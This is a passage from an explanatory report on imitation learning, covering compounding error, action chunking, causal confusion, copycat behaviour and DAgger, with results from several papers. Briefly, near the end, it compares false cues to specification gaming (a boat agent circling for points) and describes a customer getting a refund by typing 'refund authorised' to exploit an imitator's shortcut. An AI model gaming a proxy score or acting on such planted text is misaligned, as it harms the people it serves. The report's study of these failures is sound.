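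That is why the imitator must use one policy for all steps. If it learns a separate rule for each second of a boat race, it can't use recordings of the tenth second to learn the rule for the eleventh. Then log|Π| grows with H, which brings back quadratic growth when every step carries reward. Most neural networks use the same parameters at every step, so they count as one policy.

The log loss matters because training is never perfect. Counting mistakes gives a similar guarantee if the imitator matches every recorded action exactly and can represent only deterministic policies. But when training stops slightly short of the best fit, the guarantee from counting mistakes again includes a factor of H, while the log-loss guarantee does not.

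The demonstrator must also be deterministic. If she sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, even a perfect copy will often disagree with her, so disagreement no longer indicates an error. For demonstrators who vary, Foster and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee, under which halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step carries reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with H². Their bound improves when the demonstrator's random choices make little difference to the outcome, as when a writer alternates between two equally good words.

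Finally, the imitator must be able to represent the demonstrator's policy. If even the best policy it can represent makes mistakes at some rate per step, the loss can again include a term proportional to RH times that rate. Neither the block-stacking robot nor the model trained on doctors' advice without their charts met this condition.

To test the theory, Foster and colleagues trained imitators to control a walking stick figure (Walker2d) and to play the Atari game BeamRider. The demonstrators were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which the researchers made deterministic, and the imitators had the same architecture with new random weights, so the theory's conditions held by design. As runs grew from 50 to 500 steps, with rewards normalised, the walker's loss stayed about the same and the BeamRider player's fell slightly.

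Two other tests were less favourable. In a simple driving task, performance got slightly worse with length. In the fourth test, a small language model had to close sets of brackets in the right order, and its loss clearly increased as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task becoming harder, since closing more brackets takes a more complicated policy, and they found that the demonstrator network's weights grew with length. Many real tasks are more like the bracket task than the walking task. A long software project, for example, involves more than repeating a short one, so developers can't assume that a fixed number of demonstrations will be enough for any length.

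### When actions are continuous

An imitator can pick exactly the same word or chess move as its demonstrator, but if the demonstrator turns a steering wheel by 3.2 degrees and the imitator turns it by 3.2001, their actions don't match. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show that an imitator can get arbitrarily close to the demonstrator's actions and still have zero probability of matching them exactly. The argument about whole runs is then uninformative, and we need to know instead whether small deviations shrink or grow.

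An imitator's small errors can grow even in a stable system, meaning one where the effect of any disturbance dies away quickly, like a marble settling in a bowl. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that on some tasks, an imitator's error in use is exponentially larger than its error in the situations the demonstrator encountered. They assumed that the system is stable both on its own and under the demonstrator's control, and that the demonstrator's actions are deterministic and change smoothly with the situation.

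In their theorem, the error grows by at least 5% per step, up to a ceiling. At 5% per step, a deviation becomes about 1.6 times as large in ten steps and about 130 times as large in 100. A robot hand that starts 0.1 millimetres off course would be about 13 millimetres off after 100 steps.

The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings but need opposite corrections. With one choice of its parameter, the core of the example works as follows. Let p be the distance from the correct course, q a second quantity that changes during the run, and u the action that affects p. The next value of p is

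$$\text{System 1: } 1.2p + 0.3q + u \qquad\qquad \text{System 2: } -0.95p + 0.3q + u.$$

The demonstrator always plays u = −0.3q, which cancels the effect of q, so p stays at zero and the two systems produce the same recordings. She knows which system she is in and would correct a nonzero p with −1.2p in System 1 or +0.95p in System 2, but she never needs to.

The imitator copies −0.3q accurately, but a small error elsewhere in the task pushes p slightly away from zero. The imitator must respond with ap, for some number a. The next deviation is (1.2 + a)p in System 1 and (a − 0.95)p in System 2. It shrinks in System 1 only if a is between −2.2 and −0.2, and in System 2 only if a is between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges don't overlap, so no single a works in both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, lets the deviation grow by 7.5% a step.

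Both systems would have recovered if the imitator had done nothing. In System 1, a positive p pushes q down, and a negative q then pulls p back. The demonstrator's action cancels that pull, which is safe for her because she can correct p directly. The imitator copies only the behaviour that appears in the recordings, so it also cancels the pull but never learns the direct correction she would have used instead.

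When Simchowitz and colleagues trained imitators on the full version of this task, their error over a rollout rose during training while their error on held-out demonstrations fell. Over long runs, purely random actions did better than every trained policy.

The theorem covers every method that learns only from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning without further access to the environment. It assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. It also assumes that the learned policy is smooth and has no memory, and that any randomness in it has the same distribution in every situation. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that every robot's errors grow exponentially. But neither a low test error nor a stable machine is enough to rule out such growth.

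The problem is worse in systems that are unstable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that error in these systems can double at every step, up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the method produces.

### Ways to stop the growth

Relaxing the assumptions suggests remedies such as action chunking, in which the imitator predicts a sequence of actions and carries out several before it looks at the situation again. Looking less often helps in a stable system because a deviation dies away by itself if the imitator doesn't react to it and amplify it.

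Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that with long enough chunks, the error over a run is at most a constant times the error in the demonstrator's situations, however long the run is. In System 1, a deviation left alone grows to about 1.6 times its original size before it shrinks, so very short chunks may not be enough. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the quantities that describe the system's stability, so it is usually modest. The guarantee also requires the imitator to carry out the whole chunk, so it doesn't hold if the imitator predicts eight actions but performs only the first before looking again.

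Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated task in which a robot hangs up a tool. The robot succeeded much more often when it carried out slightly longer chunks, while the number of actions it predicted mattered much less. They warn that chunking "is not a silver bullet", because it relies on the system being stable without feedback. Robot arms often meet this condition when the policy only commands a position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there, but a balancing robot that receives raw motor commands may fall over during a chunk.

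Diffusion policies, which produce an action by starting from random noise and refining it step by step, avoid a different assumption, that a policy's randomness is the same in every situation. In the example above, a policy could choose between the two corrections by tossing a coin at every step. The right choice removes the deviation at once, and the wrong one multiplies it by 2.15. Large errors, otherwise routine, become rare. After ten steps, the deviation survives in only one run in 1,024, though there it is about 2,100 times its original size.

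In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, a diffusion policy did better than plain cloning, and having it choose actions in chunks of four or eight helped further. But they also proved that errors still compound somewhat for a broad class of smooth random policies. It also isn't clear that diffusion policies help real robots for the same reason, since in practice these policies rarely split their choices between distinct options.

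The other remedy is to change the recordings. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain cloning avoids exponential growth if the recorded situations are spread smoothly in every direction. In the example, even a few recordings with p away from zero would show which correction the demonstrator uses. Skilled demonstrators rarely provide such recordings, because they stay on course.

Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise during demonstrations. The demonstrator chooses an action, the machine carries out a slightly disturbed version, and the recording stores the action she intended. The disturbance pushes the machine off course, and her next choices show how to bring it back. If the recording stored the disturbed action, the imitator would learn the noise too. They also leave some runs undisturbed, because constant noise shifts the whole path away from the one the imitator should follow.

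Adding noise to the demonstrations works even when the system is unstable on its own, provided that it is stable under the demonstrator's control and that the system and her policy are smooth. On simulated running tasks (HalfCheetah and Humanoid), adding noise once, before training, did about as well as or better than methods such as DAgger, in which the demonstrator repeatedly says what to do in situations the imitator reached. The noise must be large enough to reveal something new but small enough to keep the machine near the course. Engineers can safely jog a robot arm in a laboratory, but adding random steering while recording motorway driving is dangerous, so they may have to collect the riskiest examples in a simulator.

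### Why robots do better when they look less often

Action chunking was common in robotics before these proofs, and people often credited its success to reduced compounding error. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) finds that reduced compounding error explains only part of the benefit, and argues that the main cause is human demonstrators' use of memory.

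Suppose a person always pauses for ten steps before gripping a part. Most robot policies receive only the last one or two camera images, which look the same throughout the pause. In the demonstrations, the person starts moving at one in ten of the steps with those images. A policy that samples its actions will wait ten steps on average, but about 4% of the time it will wait more than 30. A policy that always takes the most likely action will wait forever. If a policy carries out 15 actions at a time, the sequence it copies includes the end of the pause.

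To separate the two explanations, Zeng and colleagues trained policies on four simulated tasks, including assembling a table and inserting a gear. Each policy took two images as input and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of those actions it carried out before receiving a new observation. With human demonstrations, success was highest when the policy carried out an intermediate number of actions. With automated demonstrators that used no more history than the policy received, success was highest with a new observation after every action or nearly every action. On the table task, the researchers then gave the automated demonstrator human-like habits, such as pauses of hidden length and repeated attempts to line up a part, and carrying out more actions between observations became advantageous again.

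The researchers tested compounding error directly by changing the amount of data. With only 100 demonstrations from the memoryless demonstrator, the policy did best when it carried out four actions at a time, as one would expect if limited data lets errors accumulate. Between 200 and 1,000 demonstrations, adding data made only a modest difference to the best number of actions. That number also didn't change much when the researchers added three rounds of 40 corrections recorded from points where the policy was failing. The corrections mainly fixed missed insertions and similar errors, and robots trained on the demonstrator with human-like habits still got stuck repeating the same movement.

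Giving the policy a longer memory removed the need for chunks. Policies for the table task learned from 1,000 demonstrations by the automated demonstrator with those habits. Those that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time succeeded up to 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best policy that saw two images. The difference was larger on two tasks with real robots, shaking a single pill out of a bottle and sliding a slip of paper into a small bag.

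| Task and images seen | Success with 2 actions at a time | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill, 2 images | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| Pill, 8 images | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Paper slip, 2 images | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Paper slip, 8 images | 85% | 70% | 55% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials. The 95% interval runs from 70% to 97% for the 90% result and from 53% to 89% for the 75% result, so the real-robot evidence for the best policies is only suggestive. Success also fell in most cases when the policy saw 12 images, because a longer history gives it more to learn from the same data. A longer history can encourage causal confusion too.

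In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) reached an overlapping conclusion in a different way. They used Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The demonstrators' actions were easier to predict from an image taken ten steps earlier than from the current one, which suggests that people act on what they saw a moment ago. The researchers then built policies that choose one new action at every step but always use an old image, and these policies matched or beat chunking.

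A delayed policy, which acts on old observations, makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so chunking's success on these tasks can't depend on making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues found that the delay reduces compounding error. On other tasks, chunking outperformed delay alone, and they identified a second benefit of chunking. A policy trained to predict a chunk learns to choose an action from the current image, from the previous one and so on, and these predictions work like those of a group of slightly different models. When they ran this policy with a random delay at each step, it matched chunking in simulation and on real robots.

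The studies disagree about how much compounding error matters. In the tool-hanging experiment by Zhang and colleagues, action chunking helped even though the demonstrator was deterministic and used no memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the small number of demonstrations may have increased compounding error, which also mattered in their own work when they used few demonstrations. The amount of data may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Zeng and colleagues also note that the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time, and that keeping only the successful runs could have made its behaviour appear to depend on history. A team with 50 demonstrations should expect chunking to help for both reasons. A team with 1,000 has reason to try a longer memory as well, since it lets the robot respond sooner when something goes wrong.

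### What an imitator does after it drifts

Once an imitator drifts, it acts in situations that nobody demonstrated, so copying no longer gives designers a reason to expect acceptable behaviour. Unlike the CoastRunners agent, it is not exploiting a score, so it is no more likely to enter the lagoon than to take any other wrong turn.

Small errors often grow into incompetence that is easy to notice and usually harmless. In experiments by Zeng and colleagues, some robots hovered over a table leg, repeating sensible approaches until time ran out, and others jittered between two ways of pushing a block. Such failures can still be dangerous in some settings, such as when a car hesitates on a railway crossing.

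An imitator can also keep acting competently after it makes a mistake. A hospital delivery robot, for example, might turn into the wrong corridor, where the doors and shelves look much like those in its recordings. It would then copy the recorded movements well, opening a door, finding a shelf and leaving a patient's medicine in the wrong ward. Similarly, a language model that has mistaken one customer for another could process a refund flawlessly for the wrong account. Greater skill makes such failures worse, because the imitator finishes the job instead of stopping.

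Prediction error on held-out demonstrations can't distinguish these cases because it is measured only on situations before the drift. It may not even show how well the imitator performs. In one Walker2d training run, Foster and colleagues found that held-out log loss tracked reward closely. When they trained with squared error instead, some policies had nearly the same held-out error but very different rewards. In the example built by Simchowitz and colleagues, lower held-out error went with worse performance.

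Developers need to test the imitator on full rollouts, at the length they plan to use, in a simulator or another setting where failure does little harm. They can plot its loss at several rollout lengths. They can also start it slightly off course and measure the deviation ten steps later. If the deviation has shrunk, the imitator recovers from errors of that size. If it is 1.6 times as large, it is growing by about 5% a step.

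The success rate doesn't distinguish between stopping and finishing the wrong job. Suppose two delivery robots each succeed in 90% of 1,000 runs. In its 100 failures, the first robot always stops in a corridor, while the second leaves medicine in the wrong ward 20 times. To tell them apart, testers have to record what changed during each failed run, including which subtasks the robot completed, for whom, and whether anyone could undo them. They should also record the first step at which the robot left the intended course, because any subtasks it completed after that point indicate that it was acting competently in the wrong place.

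The second robot needs to check that it is in the right ward before it hands anything over, and to stop if it can't tell. More practice at opening doors and placing parcels would not help.

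## When the imitator relies on the wrong inputs

An imitator can also fail as soon as it takes control, even on a road that looks just like the recorded ones. One reason is causal confusion, in which the imitator relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions without causing them. Held-out recordings usually don't reveal the problem, because the same cue predicts the demonstrator's actions there too.

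### The brake light

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with two imagined imitators that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake in response to a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes.

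When a pedestrian steps into the road, the driver brakes, which turns on the brake light in the next frame. The pedestrian is usually still there, so the driver keeps braking. The light and her current braking are correlated because both result from what happened a moment earlier, but the light doesn't influence her, and she would brake just the same if it were disconnected. In general, the previous situation and action affect every part of the current situation, but the demonstrator responds to only some of those parts.

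Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and includes five stops, each with 20 frames of braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and at the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That makes ten errors, so the rule is 99% accurate. When the rule controls the car, it misses all five stops, because the light comes on only if the imitator brakes and the imitator brakes only if the light is on. If a passenger presses the brake once, the imitator will keep braking forever.

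Comparing two probabilities shows that the light is a cue for braking and not a cause of it. In this recording, the driver brakes 95% of the time when the light is on, so P(brake | light on) = 0.95. If somebody switched the light on at random moments, she would brake 10% of the time, the same as her overall rate, so P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.10. Behaviour cloning learns the first probability, but an imitator whose own actions control the light needs the second.

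### More information, worse performance

To test this, de Haan and colleagues trained imitators on two control tasks and three Atari games. The control tasks were MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The games were Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. One version of each imitator also received the demonstrator's previous action, which in the games was drawn as a small number in a corner of the screen. The other version saw the ordinary screen in the games and received random noise in place of the previous action in the control tasks.

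All the imitators reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those that did not see the previous action earned rewards that approached the demonstrator's as the training set grew. The imitators that did see it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the imitator that saw the previous action had the lower held-out loss but also the lower reward.

The researchers added that cue on purpose, but they also cite a driving experiment where nobody planted one. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Wang, Devin and colleagues trained imitators to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, with the game's navigation system as the demonstrator. Some imitators also received the car's recent path.

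| | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|
| "Perplexity" on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.834 |
| Average distance between interventions | 268.95 | 144.92 |
| Interventions per 100 metres | 1.30 | 2.94 |
| Collisions per 100 metres | 3.38 | 6.49 |

The table's "perplexity" is a negative log-likelihood. If it is an average per action in natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitator with history gave the demonstrator's action a typical probability of 43%, compared with 37% without history. The imitator with history therefore predicted better, but it drove much worse. The exact sizes of the driving gaps are doubtful, because collision counts varied widely between runs and the distances don't match the intervention rates in any simple way. But the imitator without history did better on all three driving measures. Ordinary overfitting can't explain this, because an overfitted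 model would have done worse on the held-out data.

The game's navigation system intervened when a car got stuck or stopped moving for 30 seconds, so the imitator with history stood still more often.

### Repeating the last action

Suppose a driver can only brake or accelerate, and on 90% of steps she repeats her previous action. The rule "repeat the last action" then predicts her correctly 90% of the time, on both the training set and held-out recordings. An imitator that uses the lights and traffic to predict her actions and gets 88% of steps right scores lower, even though it drives far better.

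If the first rule controls a car stopped at a red light, the car never starts. Its last action was to brake, so it brakes again at every step, even after the light turns green. If the imitator samples its actions instead of picking the most likely one, it sets off on 10% of steps, whatever colour the light is.

Recording more often makes the rule look better. If the camera takes ten times as many frames per second, the driver changes her action on only about 1% of steps, and the same useless rule is 99% accurate.

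Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when a demonstrator's successive actions are strongly correlated and the imitator can infer past actions from its input. For example, two successive camera frames can reveal whether a car was braking, even if the input doesn't include past actions directly.

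Researchers looked for copying of past actions in six simulated robots by training a small network to predict each action from the previous nine actions alone. In every task, the imitator's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. In Hopper, the prediction error for the imitator was about an eighth of that for the demonstrator. Imitators that repeated themselves more also tended to earn less of the demonstrator's reward, and some imitators of a running robot never started to move.

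Driving researchers had already found the same failure, which they called the inertia problem. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained imitators to drive in the CARLA simulator using a single image and the car's speed as inputs. In the recordings, a car that is standing still nearly always stays still for the next step, so the imitators associated low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

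Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and measured the share of runs that failed because the car stood still, with no throttle applied, for at least the last eight seconds. That share rose with the amount of data, and training on only 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. They attribute this to extra hours mostly adding more examples of common situations, so that the variety of the data grows more slowly than its amount.

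*Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) introduces a newer benchmark, designed to measure copying by keeping the past the same and changing the destination. It starts with 3,888 real traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, each of which gives the planner one second of history. The researchers added other destinations that the car could reach by turning, changing lanes or going straight, for a total of 9,096 test cases. In simulation, an imitation-based planner reached its destination in 51.0% of the original scenarios but only 20.6% of the larger set. Success on the larger set rose to 30.8% when the researchers followed whichever of the planner's six predicted paths came nearest to the destination.

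A copycat planner would show this drop, but the drop could also have another cause. The planner's network received past movements and a map, but not the destination. Without the destination, a planner will often go straight where it should turn left, even if it has learned no shortcut. The benchmark does show that success on recorded routes is a poor guide to success on other routes.

### Mistaking its own actions for evidence

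The copycat could in principle have watched the traffic light, but sometimes the imitator lacks information the demonstrator had. The model trained on doctors' advice, for example, was not given the patients' charts. In those transcripts, a doctor who recommends penicillin has checked that the patient isn't allergic, so the best prediction after a recommendation is that the doctor will carry on as if there is no allergy. If the recommendation came from the model, nobody has checked, and the chance of an allergy is still 10%. But when the patient asks whether the drug is safe for her, the model's answer will be yes, as the doctors' would have been.

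Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this self-delusion in *Shaking the foundations*. A sequence model predicts each item from all the earlier ones. From recordings, it correctly learns that the demonstrator's past actions hold clues about what the demonstrator knew. When the model itself acts, some of the past actions are its own, and they hold no such clues.

One example has five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which machine is best and picks it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator learns from many recordings with different best machines, but nobody tells it which machine is best in a given game.

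Suppose it starts by picking machine 3 at random and wins nothing. Let θ be the best machine, a the action and o the outcome. If the imitator treats its own choice as the demonstrator's, it uses

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

For machine 3, the last two factors multiply to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. For each of the other four, they give 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that machine 3 is best is therefore 0.15/(0.15 + 4 × 0.075), or 33%, up from 20% before the loss. The right calculation drops the middle factor, because the imitator chose without knowing θ:

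$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a).$$

This gives 0.25/(0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or 7.7%. The two calculations move further apart with each loss.

| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is best, counting own choices as evidence | Probability that it is best, counting payouts only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

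The 67% would be correct for someone watching the demonstrator, since a person who knows the machines and keeps playing a losing one probably has a reason. For the imitator, every choice, even a losing one, makes it more likely to repeat that choice. Ortega and colleagues show three simulated games of 20 rounds for each method. With the first calculation, the imitator settled mainly on a wrong machine in two of the three games. With the second, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one.

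A larger model or more recordings wouldn't help, because the first calculation is the correct way to predict the recordings. The problem shrinks if the imitator quickly sees evidence of what the demonstrator knew. For example, a few hundred payouts would outweigh any early choices if the imitator kept trying all the machines. Language models are exposed to the problem because everything they write becomes part of the text they predict from. A model that has just invented a birthday may continue as though the writer had looked it up. Ortega and colleagues support their argument with theory and a toy simulation, but don't measure how often this affects real language models.

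### Why recordings alone can't identify the cause

Better statistics may not be enough to separate causes from false cues without new experiments. Standard methods look for inputs that still help predict the action once everything about the previous step is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, where the demonstrator responds to two inputs and the previous action is a false cue. They measured how much information each input shares with the demonstrator's action.

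| Input | Information shared with the action (bits) | The same, once the previous step is known |
|---|---|---|
| True cause 1 | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| True cause 2 | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (false cue) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

In the middle column, the false cue looks more important than one of the true causes. In the last column, all three figures are close to zero, so someone using a standard method would conclude that the demonstrator responds to none of them. The car's old state and the last action exactly determine its new state, so the new state adds no information once those are known, even though the demonstrator uses it to steer. Many real systems have parts that are this predictable.

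Ortega and colleagues point out that when some information is hidden from the imitator, even a dataset containing every possible sequence is not enough. Suppose developers try to train the slot-machine imitator by letting it choose a machine and then checking what the demonstrator did. If it picks a different machine from the one in the recording, the recording can't show what would have happened next. The developers could switch to a recording that begins with the imitator's choice, but the best machine in that game may be a different one.

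Developers therefore need information beyond the recordings. They may already know that a driver never looks at the brake light, for example, or have footage from cars with broken lights. Otherwise, they have to change the suspected cue and see what the demonstrator does, or let the imitator act and see how well it performs.

### Remedies and what they need

De Haan and colleagues search for the right inputs by experiment. If an imitator has n inputs, each of which may or may not influence the demonstrator, there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs. They represent each graph as a list G of ones and zeros and train a single network f on randomly chosen lists:

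$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\; G).$$

The symbol ⊙ means that the network receives zero in place of every input marked 0. The network also receives the graph G, so it contains a separate policy for every graph. The researchers then run some of these policies, record the total reward from each run, and use linear regression to estimate which inputs help. They use those estimates to choose later policies.

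On MountainCar and Hopper, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs and identified the true causes. It also worked on the three Atari games after another network had compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. Thirty inputs allow more than a billion graphs, so the regression is manageable only because it assumes that each input contributes separately. The method also requires each cause to have its own input, and performance fell when the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together.

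This remedy reintroduces a score, the reward from each run. Because the score only determines which inputs the imitator uses, it leaves much less room for gaming than ordinary reinforcement learning does. But designers still have to write a score that separates good runs from bad ones, and they need somewhere safe to run bad policies. The alternative is to ask the demonstrator what to do in situations where the candidate policies disagree most, which helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the Atari games.

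If designers already know that the false cue is the past action, they can remove it without any new runs. Deleting the whole history is too crude, because a single observation may not show how fast anything is moving. Wen and colleagues keep the history but train a second network, the adversary, to predict the previous action from the imitator's internal summary of its observations. The imitator is trained to predict the next action while making the previous one harder for the adversary to predict. The adversary also receives the true next action, so the training doesn't push the imitator to discard information that the two actions share. A further penalty reduces unneeded detail in the summary. The table gives average rewards on robots whose speed the imitators couldn't observe directly.

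| Robot | Latest observation only | Two observations | Two observations, traces of the last action removed | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

The method helped a lot on three of these robots and hardly at all on Humanoid. It gave no significant improvement when the input was images.

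*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for camera input. One part of the network receives the history and learns to predict only the change in action, a_t − a_{t−1}. The last action is much less useful for predicting this change, so this part has to rely on evidence that the action should change, such as a pedestrian stepping out. A second part receives the current image and the first part's summary of the history, and chooses the action. The researchers block the second part's training signal from reaching the first. Otherwise, the first part would start to pass on the last action again.

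Chuang and colleagues tested their method in CARLA on 100 runs in dense traffic, with the car's speed withheld. Plain cloning completed 13 runs from a single image and 34 from seven images. Their method completed 52, though the part of it that predicts changes completed none on its own. The adversarial method completed 31, slightly fewer than plain cloning with the same history.

Unlike in the Grand Theft Auto experiment, history helped even the plain imitator here, probably because these cars had no other way to judge speed. A team that gives a robot a longer memory to deal with pauses, as in the previous section, should check whether the robot also starts to copy its own past actions.

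Codevilla and colleagues tried a simpler change, training the network to estimate the car's speed from the image as well as to drive. This encourages the network to detect what determines speed, such as traffic lights and free space. In an unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

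None of these changes to the network gives the imitator information that only the demonstrator had. In the slot machine example, Ortega and colleagues address this by letting the imitator make its own choices while a demonstrator who knows the best machine says what she would have done at each step. The imitator then learns from histories that contain its own uninformed actions, and stops treating those actions as evidence of which machine is best. DAgger collects similar labels to deal with unfamiliar situations. Labels collected for that purpose become less useful as the imitator gets better at predicting the demonstrator, but when the demonstrator knows something the imitator doesn't, developers need them however good the imitator is.

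### How this resembles specification gaming

The brake-light rule fits the literal definition of specification gaming. It meets the objective of predicting recorded actions on 99% of frames, but the designers wanted a car that stops for pedestrians. Chuang and colleagues describe copying as a case of shortcut learning, in which a neural network finds an easier solution than the one its designers intended.

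The held-out score can also mislead developers, as a proxy reward would. In Hopper, using Wen and colleagues' adversary without the extra penalty made the imitator's error on held-out actions about ten times larger but more than doubled its reward. A developer who chose between the two versions by held-out error would have picked the one that earned less reward.

The boat in CoastRunners kept earning points as long as it circled, because the flaw was in the score. The brake-light rule, by contrast, does well only on the demonstrator's recordings. If developers took frames from the imitator's own driving and asked the demonstrator what she would do in each, the rule would fail at the first pedestrian under the same objective. Developers can therefore correct causal confusion with better data, whereas more practice at the boat race would only have reinforced the circling.

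An imitator that relies on the wrong inputs, like one that has drifted, has no score to exploit, so it is more likely to stall or repeat itself than to pursue something its designers didn't want.

Other people may still exploit the shortcut. Suppose the shop's software adds "refund authorised" to the case notes once the clerk decides to pay, and the recordings contain the notes as they looked afterwards. An imitator can learn to pay whenever the phrase appears. A customer may then get a refund by typing "refund authorised" into a request, even though the imitator was never rewarded for paying.

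### Testing which inputs matter

Developers can start by looking for inputs that the demonstrator's action produces or that somebody records after it, such as a brake light, a speed reading or a case note. They can then train a second imitator without the suspected input and compare the two over full rollouts. If the second does better, causal confusion is a likely cause of the first one's errors. If both do badly, the input may contain necessary information as well as the false cue. Developers can also cover the input in an imitator they have already trained. This avoids training another one, but the results are harder to interpret because a black rectangle on the dashboard may itself be unlike anything in the training data.

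A more direct test changes only the cue. Chuang and colleagues took moments when the car was moving and the imitator had chosen to keep going, then replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, so the car seemed to have been standing still. The plain imitator then chose to stop in 40.88% of cases, even with no red light, vehicle or pedestrian ahead. With residual action prediction, the figure was 16.18%. Past images also show how fast other cars are moving, so some changes in behaviour may be reasonable. Testers should pick scenes in which the right action is the same with or without the cue, such as an empty road with the brake light switched on.

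Developers should also rank several versions of the imitator by held-out error and again by rollout performance. If the two rankings differ, as they did in Pong and Grand Theft Auto, developers can't rely on held-out error to choose a version. Adding Wen and colleagues' check for repetition takes little extra work, since it uses only the actions from the demonstrator's and imitator's runs.

They should run these tests on the exact model they plan to use. Codevilla and colleagues trained two imitators with the same data and settings but different random seeds. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing was in the way and ran out of time.

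Developers also need to measure both stalls and collisions. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that a method can fix inertia by speeding the car up, but cause crashes instead. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added reinforcement learning to their planner. On the larger set of destinations, the share of cars that got stuck fell from 44.7% to 1.3%, and completed trips rose from 30.8% to 49.6%. But collisions also increased, from 15.6% to 22.3%, and the share of cars that left the road rose from 8.9% to 26.8%.

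## Correcting the imitator on its own mistakes

Developers who train only on recordings can miss both drift and false cues. The main remedy is to let the imitator act, ask the demonstrator what she would have done in the situations it got into, and train on her answers.

### Labelling the imitator's own runs

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

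1. Record the demonstrator doing the task and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Run the imitator and save every situation it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator which action she would take in each of those situations.
4. Add her answers to the data and train a new imitator on everything collected so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then keep the imitator that does best in validation.

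The imitator's actions determine which situations enter the data, but the training targets are always the demonstrator's actions.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a floating track that a kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and the imitator steered by applying a linear formula to a tiny image of the screen. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. With ordinary cloning, extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the imitator almost never fell off after five rounds, and never after 15.

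In one experiment, imitators learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program. Those trained only on recordings of the planner's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the planner always jumped from a distance and the recordings didn't show what to do right next to one. Imitators trained with DAgger got stuck in the same places during early rounds, but the planner labelled those situations with the action it would take, and later versions learned to get out.

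### How much one wrong action can cost

DAgger helps most when the demonstrator could undo the imitator's mistakes. Theorists measure this with the recoverability parameter, μ. Imagine that someone forces one action on the demonstrator and then gives her back control. The forced action costs her some reward over the rest of the run, and μ is the largest such cost across all situations and actions:

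$$\mu = \max_{x,a,h}\big[Q_h(x, a^\star) - Q_h(x, a)\big].$$

Here a* is the demonstrator's own choice, and Q_h(x, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in situation x at step h and letting the demonstrator act from then on. If e_own is the rate at which the imitator disagrees with the demonstrator in the situations the imitator itself reaches, then

$$\text{loss} \le \mu H e_{\text{own}}.$$

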